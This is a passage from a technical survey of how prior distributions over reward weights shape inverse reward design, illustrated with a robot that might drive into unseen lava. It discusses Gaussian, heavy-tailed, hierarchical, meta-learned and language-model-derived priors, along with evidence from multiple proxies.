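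*Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes two Gaussian priors for agents that must prepare for a reward they haven't yet been given. The white-noise prior makes the reward of every state independent. In a finite world, its formula gives each state a variance of one divided by that state's share of the training data, so a state that makes up 1% of the data has a standard deviation of 10. For lava that never appears in the data, the variance is infinite, and the prior is as unusable as a uniform one without limits. The other prior penalises differences between the rewards of successive states. It suits rewards that change gradually, but around lava it would be a poor choice, because a lava cell next to a dirt cell would seem likely to be about as good as dirt. (The paper calls this a Dirichlet prior, but it is unrelated to the Dirichlet distribution.)

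### Signs and fixed totals

An engineer is often surer of a weight's sign than of its size. If she is certain that Alice doesn't like grass, she can use a prior that covers only negative weights, such as half a Gaussian or an exponential, and the agent won't need evidence to learn the sign. But if she is wrong, no amount of evidence will correct the agent, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero. A less strict prior puts 95% of the probability on the negative side, so evidence can still change the sign. She should also be wary of making every unfamiliar feature negative, since the robot would then avoid harmless new things, such as a doormat, as well as dangerous ones, such as lava.

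Restricting rewards to a fixed range also shifts the prior mean. Choi and Kim describe five states in a row, with true rewards of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. They give the two ends Gaussian priors centred on the true values, with variance 1, and restrict both rewards to between 0 and 1. From the leftmost state, an agent that uses the posterior mean wrongly chooses the action that returns it there instead of heading right, while one that uses the MAP estimate makes no mistake. Choi and Kim attribute the error to averaging over rewards that conflict with the expert's behaviour. The limits probably contributed too. Cutting the Gaussians off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54, so before seeing evidence the agent expected the two ends to be almost equally good.

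The Dirichlet distribution combines a sign constraint with a fixed total. All the weights are positive and add up to one, and the density is proportional to

w₁^(α−1) × w₂^(α−1) × … × wₙ^(α−1)

With α = 1, every such list of weights is equally plausible. A smaller α favours a few large weights, and a larger one favours equal weights. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) uses a Dirichlet prior on the rewards of states, partly because the fixed total separates the size of the rewards from the expert's reliability. In IRD this would resolve the trade-off between β and the scale of the weights. Restricting state rewards to positive values is often harmless, since adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't change the best plan when every run has the same length. The restriction does matter for feature weights, because it prevents Alice from having a negative weight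 on lava.

### Few changes and few features

Recent work uses "prior" for structural assumptions as well as for probability distributions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) studies an expert whose reward can change from one time step to the next. Many reward sequences would explain the expert's policy, so the paper uses priors to choose between them. The sparsity prior selects the sequence with the fewest changes over time, not the fewest non-zero weights. The rank prior selects a reward built from as few features as possible, and the algorithm also has to find those features.

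For sparsity, a simple algorithm provably finds the minimum number of reward changes in polynomial time, although problems of this kind are generally hard. It starts at the last time step and works backwards, extending the current interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new interval. For rank, the task is to minimise the rank of a matrix subject to linear constraints, which can be tackled with convex approximations.

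The theorem guarantees that the chosen reward has the fewest changes, but not that it is the true one. If several rewards tie for the fewest changes, the algorithm may pick any of them. A constant lava weight of −10 and a constant lava weight of zero both involve no changes, so this prior would not help Alice's robot.

### Dividing a weight between two sensors

The shape of the prior affects the robot with two sensors that always agree in training. Suppose the proxy fixes the sum of the two weights for some terrain at 4 but gives no information about how that sum is split. If the two weights are independent under the prior, the probability density of any split is then proportional to P(w₁) × P(4 − w₁).

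With Gaussian priors and σ = 1, this is proportional to exp(−[w₁² + (4 − w₁)²]/2). The sum of squares is smallest when both weights are 2, so the even split is the most likely. With Laplace priors and b = 1, the exponent is −(|w₁| + |4 − w₁|), which equals −4 for every w₁ between 0 and 4. All splits in that range are therefore equally likely. With standard Cauchy priors, the density is proportional to

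1 / ([1 + w₁²] × [1 + (4 − w₁)²])

The denominator is 5 × 5 = 25 at the even split and 16 when w₁ is about 0.27 or 3.73. These two splits give one sensor nearly all the weight, and the density at each is 1.56 times the density at the even split.

| Prior on each weight | Most likely w₁ | Average w₁ | Standard deviation | Probability that w₁ is between 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.71 | 84% |
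| Laplace, b = 1 | anything from 0 to 4 | 2 | 1.54 | 40% |
| Cauchy, c = 1 | 0.27 or 3.73 | 2 | 2.24 | 28% |

The averages are the same because each prior treats the two sensors alike. An agent that plans with the posterior mean reward would therefore behave the same way under all three priors. In Lavaland, it would value a lava cell at 0.4, the same value an even split gives, whichever prior the engineer chose. If the agent used the MAP estimate instead, its behaviour would depend heavily on her choice, and the Laplace prior would not give a unique estimate.

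Whether a Cauchy prior favours one sensor also depends on its scale, c, because the prior has two peaks only if the absolute value of the sum exceeds 2c. With c = 1 and Lavaland's sums of 1 and −0.2, the even split would be the most likely, as with the Gaussian. An engineer who expects one sensor to carry all the weight therefore needs a scale that is small relative to the likely size of that weight.

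### Centring the prior on the proxy

The priors in the table are centred on zero. An engineer could instead centre the prior on the weights that Alice wrote:

P(w) ∝ exp(−‖w − w̃‖²/2σ²)

A Gaussian prior centred on Alice's proxy weights assumes that her numbers are close to what she meant and equally likely to be too high or too low. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-person Zero-sum Games* (2014) recommends Gaussian priors as a simple way to represent uncertainty around a nominal reward. The assumption is reasonable if Alice considered every feature and was only unsure about the exact numbers.

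With two sensors, a proxy-centred prior removes the symmetry between them. If Alice put all the weight of 4 on the first sensor, the most likely split and the average split are both 4 and 0. In Lavaland, the average value of a lava cell rises from 0.4 to 1, the same as the target, and an agent that plans with the average heads for the lava.

A proxy-centred prior with a small σ assumes that a feature Alice left out probably matters little. It makes the same assumption whether her training environment was full of lava or had none, whereas in IRD the omission can be evidence of this only if there was lava. An engineer can bring the prior closer to IRD by using a small σ for features that varied in training and a large σ for the rest.

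The prior's centre can also come from other knowledge. In a simulated car race, Choi and Kim centred the goal's weight on 1 and the other four weights on 0, assuming they knew only that the driver wanted to finish. One driver also had a true weight of 0.1 on going fast. The posterior mean for that weight was 0.32 and the MAP estimate was 0.29, while both methods kept the goal's weight close to 1. The agents took longer than the driver to reach the goal because they overvalued driving fast and stayed on the track. The driver took 20 steps on average, the MAP agent 25 and the posterior-mean agent 33.

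Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, tested a prior centred on a written reward. Their robot infers what a person wants from the state in which it finds a room. If Alice has been walking about and a fragile vase in her way is still intact, she probably cares about the vase, even if the reward she wrote mentions only reaching the purple door. Their main method infers a reward from the state of the room and adds a multiple of the written one. An appendix describes a Bayesian alternative, which starts with a Gaussian prior over Alice's true reward, centred on the written reward, updates it on the state of the room, and uses the MAP estimate as the robot's reward.

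Shah and colleagues consider the Bayesian version a heuristic, though it looks principled. Alice has already arranged the room as she likes it, so she presumably gives the robot a reward to change something. Her written reward will therefore differ predictably from the preferences that shaped the room, whereas a Gaussian prior centred on it treats the differences as random. But if the prior gave the written reward little weight, the robot might not do the task. In three small grid worlds, the two methods performed very similarly across the prior widths tested, with slight evidence that adding the rewards was more robust.

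Another of their tests resembles the lava problem. A vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it. The method inferred a weight close to zero for it, and the robot broke the vase. Centring the prior on the written reward wouldn't have helped, because that reward had no weight on vases either. When the robot was instead unsure where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because her shortest route from some starting points would have gone through it.

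### Counting the proxy twice

Shah and colleagues base the prior on the written reward and use the state of the room as evidence. IRD already uses the proxy as evidence, so an engineer who also centres the prior on the proxy counts it twice.

In the detour example with β = 1, one proxy raised the agent's confidence in Alice's preference from 50% to 73%. If the engineer also lets that proxy shape the prior just as strongly, the agent's confidence rises to 88%, as if Alice had independently written the proxy twice. Starting from 10%, it reaches 45% instead of 23%.

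There is a legitimate way to use the numbers themselves. Alice's numbers may carry information beyond the behaviour they produce, perhaps because people tend to write weights close to the ones they mean. An engineer who believes this can make it part of her model of the designer:

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃ − ‖w − w̃‖²/2σ²)

She must then normalise the whole expression over the proxies Alice could have written, and she still needs a separate prior on w. This avoids the double counting, but for lava it relies on Alice having thought about it when she gave it a weight of zero. Under the trajectory approximation to Z̃(w), the likelihood already peaks at the proxy as written, so adding such a term would favour a literal reading even more.

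### When doubt about the proxy changes nothing

Being unsure of the proxy is not enough to make an agent depart from it, as Stuart Armstrong shows in a 2019 blog post, *All I know is Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.

Let V be the proxy reward, U the true reward and W = U − V the error. If the agent considers every error W as likely as its opposite, −W, the errors cancel on average, however large they might be. The expected true reward of any plan then equals its proxy reward, so an agent that maximises expected true reward also maximises the proxy. A Gaussian prior centred on the proxy has this symmetry, so without other evidence, widening it does not change the agent's behaviour.

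Armstrong argues that people who worry about Goodhart's law don't really believe in this symmetry. Suppose a factory owner wants nails but rewards straight pieces of metal. A powerful agent would make vast numbers of metal pieces and hardly any nails. The opposite error would mean that the owner's true reward was twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails, which nobody would want.

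He therefore adds an assumption: the plan that maximises the proxy, π_V, is worse in true reward than some default plan, π₀. Substituting U = V + W and rearranging gives

W(π₀) − W(π_V) > V(π_V) − V(π₀) ≥ 0

The last step holds because no plan has a higher proxy reward than π_V. If an error W satisfies this condition, −W does not, so the errors no longer cancel.

In the lava map from the first section, the lava route has a proxy reward of 1.2 and the grass route has 0.8. If only the lava weight, L, is uncertain, with a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the lava route's expected reward is 1.2 and the agent takes it. If the grass route is the default and we assume it is truly better, L must be below −0.13, the break-even weight found earlier. This lowers the average lava weight to −0.88 and the lava route's expected reward to −1.45, so the agent takes the grass route.

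As Armstrong notes, the assumption rules out more when the agent is better at maximising the proxy. If the agent had found a route over three cells of lava with a proxy reward of 3.2, L would have to be below −0.8.

A commenter on the post objects that the agent may find another plan that exploits the proxy. Suppose the map has a third route that has a proxy reward of 1.1 and crosses three cells of swamp, which was also absent from training. If the lava and swamp weights are independent, the assumption about the lava route has no bearing on swamp, so the agent goes through the swamp. The commenter suggests assuming that every plan with too high a proxy reward is worse than the default, but suspects that this may only be a complicated way of telling the agent to settle for a moderate score. Armstrong claims only that his assumption greatly reduces the harm, not that it is enough to find a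 good reward.

An engineer can also break the symmetry directly by making the prior lopsided. Suppose she spreads part of the probability evenly between −9 and 0 and the rest evenly between 0 and 9. With 50% below zero, the average lava weight is 0, and the robot drives into the lava on the original two-route map. Raising that share to 52% lowers the average to −0.18, which is enough to make the robot go around the lava.

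## Priors learned from other tasks, earlier teaching and language models

An engineer can estimate a prior from earlier tasks, from what the same person has already taught the robot, or by asking a language model. For example, Alice's proxy doesn't show how she feels about lava, but if twenty earlier customers had lava in their yards and all of them penalised it, a robot starting work for Alice has good reason to expect that she would too.

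### Designers as a group

A hierarchical model treats each designer's weights as a draw from a shared distribution, and infers that distribution along with the weights. The engineer specifies only a hyperprior, which is a prior over possible shared distributions. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* applies this approach to learning from demonstrations and distinguishes two versions. Empirical Bayes finds the single shared distribution that best fits the earlier tasks and uses it as the prior. Hierarchical Bayes keeps a posterior over possible shared distributions.

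In both versions, the group pulls a new designer's weights towards its average. Suppose designers' grass weights are Gaussian with mean m and variance τ², and Alice's own evidence, taken alone, puts her weight at y with variance s². The posterior mean is then

(τ²y + s²m) / (τ² + s²)

With m = −1, τ² = 0.25, y = 0.5 and s² = 0.75, Alice's own evidence gets a weight of one quarter and the group mean gets three quarters, so the estimate is −0.625. Her evidence alone would make it 72% likely that she likes grass. Adding the group prior lowers that to 7%. If Alice is typical, the prior has corrected a misleading proxy. If she is one of the few people who like grass, it would take six independent pieces of such evidence to bring the estimate up to zero.

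The strength of the pull depends on τ², which is hard to estimate from a few people. If there were only two earlier designers, with grass weights of −0.9 and −1.1, the sample variance would be 0.02 and the estimate for Alice would be −0.96. But even if the true variance were 0.25, two random designers would have weights within 0.2 of each other 22% of the time. Empirical Bayes can treat the small sample variance as the true one, while hierarchical Bayes allows for larger values.

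A robot can also learn the correlation between the grass and lava weights from earlier designers, which it could not do from Alice's proxy. If it knew the weights of twenty designers exactly, it could estimate a correlation of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.17, which would make −0.5 very unlikely. But if none of their yards had lava either, the estimate of the lava weight depends on the hyperprior, which the engineer still has to choose.

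The 2011 paper tested the idea on random decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. The hierarchical model lost less reward than a model that assumed the same reward for every demonstration. Its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward model slowly got worse. However, the simulated rewards came from a hierarchical model of the same kind, so the tasks shared a distribution, as the model assumes.

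### A starting point learned from other tasks

When the reward is a neural network, a distribution over its weights is difficult to write down or estimate. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn good starting values for the weights. For each training task, their algorithm adjusts the network slightly to fit some of the demonstrations, then checks how well the resulting reward predicts the others. It changes the starting values until these predictions are good across the tasks. For a new task, it starts from the learned values and takes a few steps to fit the new demonstrations.

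Stopping after a few gradient steps has the same effect as a Gaussian prior centred on the starting values. For a single weight whose error is quadratic with curvature h, a step of size α closes a fraction αh of the remaining distance to the best-fitting value, so k steps cover 1 − (1 − αh)^k of the whole distance. A MAP estimate covers h/(h + p) of it, where p is the prior's precision (one divided by its variance). With h = 1 and α = 0.1, five steps cover 41% of the distance, equivalent to a prior precision of 1.4, and twenty steps cover 88%, equivalent to a precision of 0.14. For deep networks, Xu and colleagues call the correspondence a coarse approximation. In a direction the data don't inform, h is zero, so the weight stays where the earlier tasks left it, however many steps the algorithm takes.

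One of their tests used household tasks in simulated houses, with 1,004 tasks for training. After five demonstrations of a new task, success rates were as follows:

| Starting point | Fetch an object and deliver it | Go to a place or object |
|---|---|---|
| Learned for fast adaptation | 52.3% | 90.7% |
| Random | 42.4% | 87.9% |
| Trained to fit all earlier tasks at once | 37.3% | 83.7% |

Xu and colleagues also report overall rates of 77.3% for their method and 65.4% for the random start. The 77.3% doesn't fit the breakdown. The other methods' totals weight the two kinds of task about equally, and the same weighting would give their method about 72%. The benefit is therefore probably closer to six percentage points than twelve. In their other test, a navigation game, learning from scratch caught up with their method after about 20 demonstrations.

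The last row shows negative transfer, in which experience with other tasks makes the agent worse at a new one. The method looked for one reward that suited all the earlier tasks reasonably well, but starting from that reward was worse than starting from random values.

### What earlier teaching covered

The earlier evidence can also come from the person the robot is working for. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee. She keeps the cup away from her laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to her. If the robot treats every aspect of her demonstrations as deliberate, it will mistake random variation in that distance for a preference.

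The researchers correct for this by editing the prior one group of features at a time. They first compute a posterior from the demonstrations and summarise it as a Gaussian. For features the person taught well, the new prior keeps the Gaussian's mean and covariance. It is flat for underspecified features, which matter but were neglected in her teaching, and concentrated near zero for irrelevant ones. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1, so even the flat part is bounded. The edit also removes any correlation between the groups, so what the robot has learned about laptops doesn't inform its beliefs about people.

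A statistical test on the variance in the demonstrations identifies the neglected features, and the researchers use OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 to judge whether features are irrelevant. They describe the task to it and ask ten times whether each feature matters. If most of the answers are "no", the feature's prior is centered on zero, with a precision equal to the share of "no" answers multiplied by the median precision of the well-taught features. A narrow majority therefore produces almost as tight a prior as a unanimous vote. If the median precision is 25, for example, ten "no" answers give a standard deviation of 0.2, and six give 0.26.

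The robot then shows the person the pairs of trajectories it expects to learn most from and asks which she prefers in each pair. It is mainly uncertain about the neglected features, so it mostly asks about those.

Merker and colleagues tested this with simulated people in two scenes. In one, the arm carries a pointed utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. In the other, it carries coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene has four features that matter and four distractors, such as the distance to a banana. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations but neglected one or two of the relevant features. Four other priors served as comparisons:

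| Prior | Neglected features | Irrelevant features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | keeps the demonstration evidence | keeps the demonstration evidence | baseline |
| Gaussian approximation | same, summarised as a Gaussian | same, summarised as a Gaussian | worse than standard |
| Extra-only | keeps the demonstration evidence | near zero | better than standard |
| Informed | flat | near zero | better than extra-only |
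| Oracle | flat, using the true list | near zero | better than informed where the test misclassified a feature |

The researchers scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the informed prior beat the standard one by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. Its largest lead was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the person had neglected both her distance from the utensil and the direction it pointed. The Gaussian summary alone made results worse, so the improvement came from the edits. The gap between the informed and extra-only priors suggests that much of the improvement came from discarding the false evidence about neglected features.

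In a user study set in the coffee scene, 12 people answered ten preference questions for each of two tasks under every condition. The conditions varied the prior and whether the robot gave an explanation, which named the neglected feature and asked people to focus on it. The informed prior and the explanation each significantly improved the inferred reward by similar amounts, and using both worked best. Explanations also lowered people's workload ratings from about 25 to 17 out of 100, though people did not significantly prefer having them.

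The study supports the prior only when the features are sorted correctly. The demonstrations came from a simulation, and the researchers supplied the correct three groups and told participants which four objectives to pursue. The study therefore didn't test GPT-5.2's judgement or whether the prior suits people with unusual wishes.

Focusing on one feature can also distort the weights on the others. In simulations with a single neglected feature, the benefit of explanations peaked after a few questions and then shrank. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others. As its weight grew, the limit on the total length of the weights forced the other weights down.

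All these experiments used demonstrations and preferences as evidence, and none used a proxy reward, so we can only infer how well the method would work for IRD. Part of it should be easier, because an engineer can find the uninformed directions exactly from the training behaviours, without a statistical test. But a single proxy has no variation that could show that Alice overlooked a feature that was present. A flat prior also needs someone to answer the questions. It has the same mean as a prior concentrated near zero, so without answers, an agent that plans with the average reward would drive into the lava under either prior.

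### Asking a language model for the reward

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to write a complete reward function for each of several simulated robot tasks, whereas GPT-5.2 was only used to identify which features matter. They centred a prior over reward functions on GPT-5's function, r₀. The agent's reward is r₀ + r′, where r′ is a correction that a neural network learns from preferences. Under a Gaussian prior centred on r₀ with variance σ², the MAP estimate minimises the error in predicting the preferences plus a penalty of r′²/2σ². In their experiments, they replaced the penalty with a rule that keeps r′ between −1 and 1, which is closer to a uniform prior that excludes any reward more than one unit from r₀.

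The researchers tested how well the prior protects against poor feedback on a task in which a robot arm presses a button. A program played the part of the person. The success rates were:

| Feedback | No prior | GPT-5's reward as prior | Hand-written prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choices | 71.8% | 94.9% | 98.5% |
| 10% of answers wrong | 16.0% | 91.3% | 98.8% |
| 15% of answers wrong | 2.3% | 48.7% | 46.0% |

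A sensible prior made a very large difference, but GPT-5's was not clearly better than the hand-written one, which only penalised the distance from hand to button and how far the button still had to move. In a four-legged walking task, the agent learned more slowly with GPT-5's reward than with a simple penalty for not staying upright. A separate test with five volunteers used a hand-written prior, so this evidence for GPT-5 comes from simulated feedback.

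GPT-5 received the source code of each task without its official reward. For a two-legged walker, it rewarded speed, an upright body and the right height, the same three quantities as the official reward. The match is less surprising because the code included functions for measuring all three. The tasks are also public benchmarks, so GPT-5's training data may have included their rewards, and an engineer's private preferences would be harder to predict.

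A language model could be very useful for setting a prior on lava, because its training text explains why people avoid it. But someone has to tell the model that the feature is lava, and the harder Lavaland worlds had no labels. An engineer who asks for a prior should also keep Alice's proxy out of the prompt, or the agent will count that evidence twice. Ten identical answers from one model shouldn't be treated as independent evidence, because a model can be consistent and still wrong.

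Some recent methods for training language models also use the word "prior" for the output of a learned reward model, but not in the sense IRD requires. *MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and uses a reward model to measure the gap in quality between them. If the scores are 0.95 and 0.91, the gap of 0.04 scales down the penalty on the rejected answer, which is nearly as good. This improved results on standard tests. But the "prior" changes with every pair and depends on which answer won, so it is not a distribution held before seeing the evidence. The formula for its probability also gives values above 1 when the learned reward of the rejected answer is positive. Lan and colleagues warn that reward models may encode biases or misrepresent human values, and this applies equally to IRD.

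### When the borrowed prior is wrong

A prior learned from a group can have a mean that matches none of its members. Suppose half of all designers have a grass weight of −2 because they are proud of their lawns, and the other half have a weight of 2 because they want the grass worn down. A Gaussian fitted to them has a mean of zero, so with little evidence from Alice, the robot would treat her as indifferent to grass, even though no designer is. A prior with two peaks would fix this if the engineer noticed the two groups.

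Language models can likewise describe the average person better than a particular one. Merker and colleagues ask the model which features "a typical human" would consider necessary. In the coffee scene, the bowl on the table is a distractor, but it would matter to Alice if she kept her goldfish in it.

An informative prior can also be hard to correct. Because Cao and colleagues limit the correction r′ to one unit, a prior reward that was wrong by three units per step would still be wrong by at least two after any number of preferences. They rescale large priors to avoid this. When the prior is small enough to correct, plentiful feedback can overcome even a very bad one. In one test, the agent still reached a 100% success rate after they reversed the sign of the hand-written reward. But their standard schedule for such tasks provides up to 5,000 preferences, whereas IRD usually has only one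 proxy.

Wrongly judging a feature irrelevant is particularly hard to undo. Suppose Alice's true weight on the distance to the bowl is −0.8, but GPT-5.2 votes eight times out of ten that the distance doesn't matter. With the earlier median precision of 25, the prior makes −0.8 about 600 times less plausible than zero. As with a choice between two proxies, an answer about two trajectories that differ only in their distance to the bowl can at most double the odds of −0.8 against zero. It therefore takes at least ten answers to make −0.8 as plausible as zero.

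The robot is unlikely to ask those ten questions, because it already treats the bowl's weight as known. If it also tells Alice to concentrate on the features it classed as neglected, it models her answers as depending only on those features, so none of her answers can change the bowl's weight directly. Classing a well-taught feature as neglected does less harm. In the coffee scene, the statistical test sometimes did this with the height above the table. The robot started with a worse estimate, but it asked about the height and recovered.

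Despite this asymmetry, GPT-5.2 is prompted to label a feature irrelevant when it is unclear whether the feature would matter. Treating unclear features as underspecified would be safer, but it would require more questions. An engineer could also interpret the votes as probabilities. With eight votes out of ten, she would give the tight prior 80% of the probability and spread the other 20% evenly between −1 and 1. A weight of −0.8 would then be only 15 times less plausible than zero, and four clear answers could outweigh that difference.

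## What further evidence can and cannot correct

A second proxy can outweigh a bad prior if Alice writes it for a suitably different yard. Repeating the first proxy adds no information about the directions in weight space that the first one left uninformed. Even with a varied set of yards, the agent cannot learn the true reward if its prior gives that reward zero probability.

### Proxies for several environments

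Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let a designer write a separate reward function for each environment she has in mind. They assume that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment, so the likelihoods multiply. If Lᵢ is the likelihood of the proxy for environment i, then

P(w | all N proxies) ∝ L₁(w) × L₂(w) × … × L_N(w) × P(w)

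The posterior includes the prior only once but has a likelihood for each of the N proxies, so the prior's influence on the informed directions fades as N grows. A direction is uninformed only if moving the weights along it changes none of the N likelihoods.

The evidence from the two-route yard concerned a single trade-off, between dirt and grass. Suppose Alice also writes proxies for a second and a third yard. In the second, the routes are identical except that one has an extra cell of dirt. In the third, one route crosses two cells of dirt and three of lava, and the other crosses four of dirt and three of grass.

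| Yard | Difference between its routes (target, dirt, grass, lava) | What the agent can now learn about |
|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 6, −3, 0) | one trade-off between dirt and grass |
| Second | (0, 1, 0, 0) | dirt and grass separately |
| Third | (0, −2, −3, 3) | lava as well |

The target weight stays uninformed because every route still reaches the target once.

How quickly the prior fades also depends on what Alice must give up to avoid lava. Suppose her lava weight is −10, β is 1, and each yard has two possible proxies, one for each route. If the routes differ only in that one crosses a cell of lava, she will almost always avoid it. But she would do nearly the same if her weight were −5, so it takes about 104 such yards to double the odds of −10 against −5. Now suppose that avoiding the lava requires a detour that lowers her reward by 7.5. She would usually take the detour with a weight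 of −10 but not with −5, so a single proxy that leads to the detour multiplies the odds of −10 against −5 by about 12.

Ratner and colleagues tested the method on people recruited online, 30 for grid worlds and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. The participants adjusted the weights with sliders, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together. Averaged over the two studies, adjusting them for one environment at a time took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best plan) in environments the participants had not seen. The participants also found this approach easier.

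The researchers made the comparison fairer by also applying IRD to the rewards that people wrote for all the environments together. Writing a separate reward for each environment still gave significantly lower regret. In follow-up tests on a wider range of grid worlds, the average advantage was smaller, at 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. It was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains, and the methods did about equally well when each contained two or all five.

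The follow-up tests also showed that easy environments are less informative. When many different rewards would have produced the desired route, people finished faster, but the inferred reward performed worse in other environments.

The paper doesn't specify the prior on the true weights, but it confines the proxies to a unit hypercube. This suggests that the similar phrase in the draft of the original IRD paper also referred to the proxies.

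### One mistake, repeated

Multiplying the likelihoods is only right if Alice makes her mistakes independently. If she copies her weights from one yard to the next, or misreads the same slider every time, the agent counts one mistake as several pieces of evidence.

In the earlier example, the detour is worth either one unit more or one unit less to Alice than the short cut, with β = 1 and even prior odds. She prefers the detour, but every proxy she writes produces the short cut. The second column below gives an agent's odds on the wrong hypothesis if it treats the proxies as independent. The third gives its odds if it allows a 10% chance that she made one decision and copied it.

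| Proxies producing the short cut | Odds if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 9.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 485 million to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |

The odds in the last column rise and then fall. Someone who slips 27% of the time is unlikely to make the same choice 20 times in a row, so such a long run suggests copying.

The user studies could not test for one important kind of shared mistake, a wrong idea of what a good route looks like. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired route and asked them to find weights that produced it. A real designer has to decide for herself which route is good, and if she has the wrong idea, she will probably have it in every yard.

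### Asking about second-best behaviour

The agent can also get more evidence from the same environment by asking better questions. In Active IRD, Mindermann and colleagues show the designer a short list of reward functions and ask which one she would rather use. The agent treats her answer as a proxy chosen from that list and updates its posterior.

Suppose Alice's training flights include a six-dollar overnight flight, an otherwise identical eight-dollar daytime flight, and a seven-dollar nonstop that she prefers to both. Her ordinary proxy picks the nonstop and gives no information about her view of overnight flights. The agent can therefore offer her a choice between two rewards that ignore stops, one that picks the six-dollar flight and one that picks the eight-dollar flight. If she chooses the second and makes no mistake, avoiding an overnight flight is worth more than two dollars to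 her.

The agent builds the list one reward at a time, choosing the rewards it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations, this worked about as well as searching through 10,000 random lists and led to much lower regret than random lists or plain IRD. Another method, which fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set one or a few of the others, also beat plain IRD. It may be easier for people, but it was tested only on simulated designers.

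The prior was favourable to the method. In most of these experiments it was uniform over a million sampled weight vectors, and the researchers drew the true reward from the same million, so the prior always included the exact answer. With 20 features, a million vectors are only about as many as a grid with two values for each weight. A real Alice's weights would almost certainly not be among them, and the agent could at best find a vector that led to similar choices.

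Better questions don't help determine the true reward for lava if the training map has no lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest designing new environments to get around it.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead describes a method that collects environments the robot meets in use. After gathering a batch, the method asks the designer to answer each question separately for every environment in it. The posterior from one batch becomes the prior for the next, so a robot that meets lava in its third batch can start learning about it then. Liampas reports that the robot adapted quickly to new features in simulated grid worlds. Until the designer answers questions about the batch with lava, the robot has to rely on its prior when acting around lava, so Liampas adds a cautious planner. The robot's model also needs a weight for lava,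 or a way of adding one, before the designer's answers can update that weight.

### When two proxies conflict

Two proxies can imply incompatible rewards, perhaps because one of them came from a wrong model of the designer. Suppose one proxy implies that Alice's weight on cake is 3 and another implies that it is 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are Gaussian and the prior is flat, Bayes' rule gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.07, so the agent becomes very confident in a value that it would have ruled out given either proxy alone.

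*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proposes Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) for such cases. To sample a reward, MIRD first picks a random proportion b. It then simulates a set of trajectories, a share b of them from an agent that follows the first proxy and the rest from one that follows the second. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that would lead an agent to produce the same average feature counts as the whole set. Repeating this with new values of b gives a distribution over rewards.

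MIRD therefore gives probability only to rewards whose behaviour in the training environment is a mixture of the behaviours the two proxies produce. If both proxies lead to crossing the same number of grass cells, so does every reward in the distribution. The engineer still chooses a distribution, but over b rather than directly over the weights.

This restriction gives a bound on regret. Write φ₁ and φ₂ for the average feature counts under the two proxies. Any reward from MIRD produces counts of αφ₁ + (1 − α)φ₂ for some α between 0 and 1, so under the true weights its behaviour is worth

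α w*·φ₁ + (1 − α) w*·φ₂

A weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of its two terms. In the yard, where the detour was worth 1.8 and the shortcut 0.6, an agent following any reward from MIRD would get at least 0.6. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound for following rewards from a combined distribution. The bound holds only if the agent plans with as much noise as the method assumes.

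The bound guarantees little if both proxies are bad, and it applies only to the environment in which the agent simulated the trajectories. If that environment had no lava, matching the feature counts leaves the lava weight undetermined. The weight then depends on how the fitting algorithm chooses among rewards that fit equally well, which is effectively a prior.

MIRD can also exclude the true reward when each proxy is partly right. In one test, the first proxy gives 3 for cake, 0 for toast and 1 for pasta, and the second gives 0 for cake, 3 for toast and 1 for pasta. If both zeros are correct, Alice wants pasta. But neither proxy leads the agent to make pasta, so no reward from MIRD does either. The agent turns its flour into dough, which can be used for cake or toast but not for pasta.

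A variant, MIRD-IF, simulates agents for every combination of the two proxies' weights, including the one for pasta. An agent that uses it keeps the flour until it knows more. But MIRD-IF gives less guidance about what to do now. Krasheninnikov and colleagues prefer MIRD when the agent has to act, and MIRD-IF when it matters more that the distribution contains the true reward.

### Rewards outside the support

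No evidence can help if the prior gives the true reward and everything close to it a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule cannot raise. As evidence accumulates, the posterior instead concentrates on the allowed rewards whose predicted choices are closest to the ones Alice makes. (The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log-probability from predicting with the wrong distribution.)

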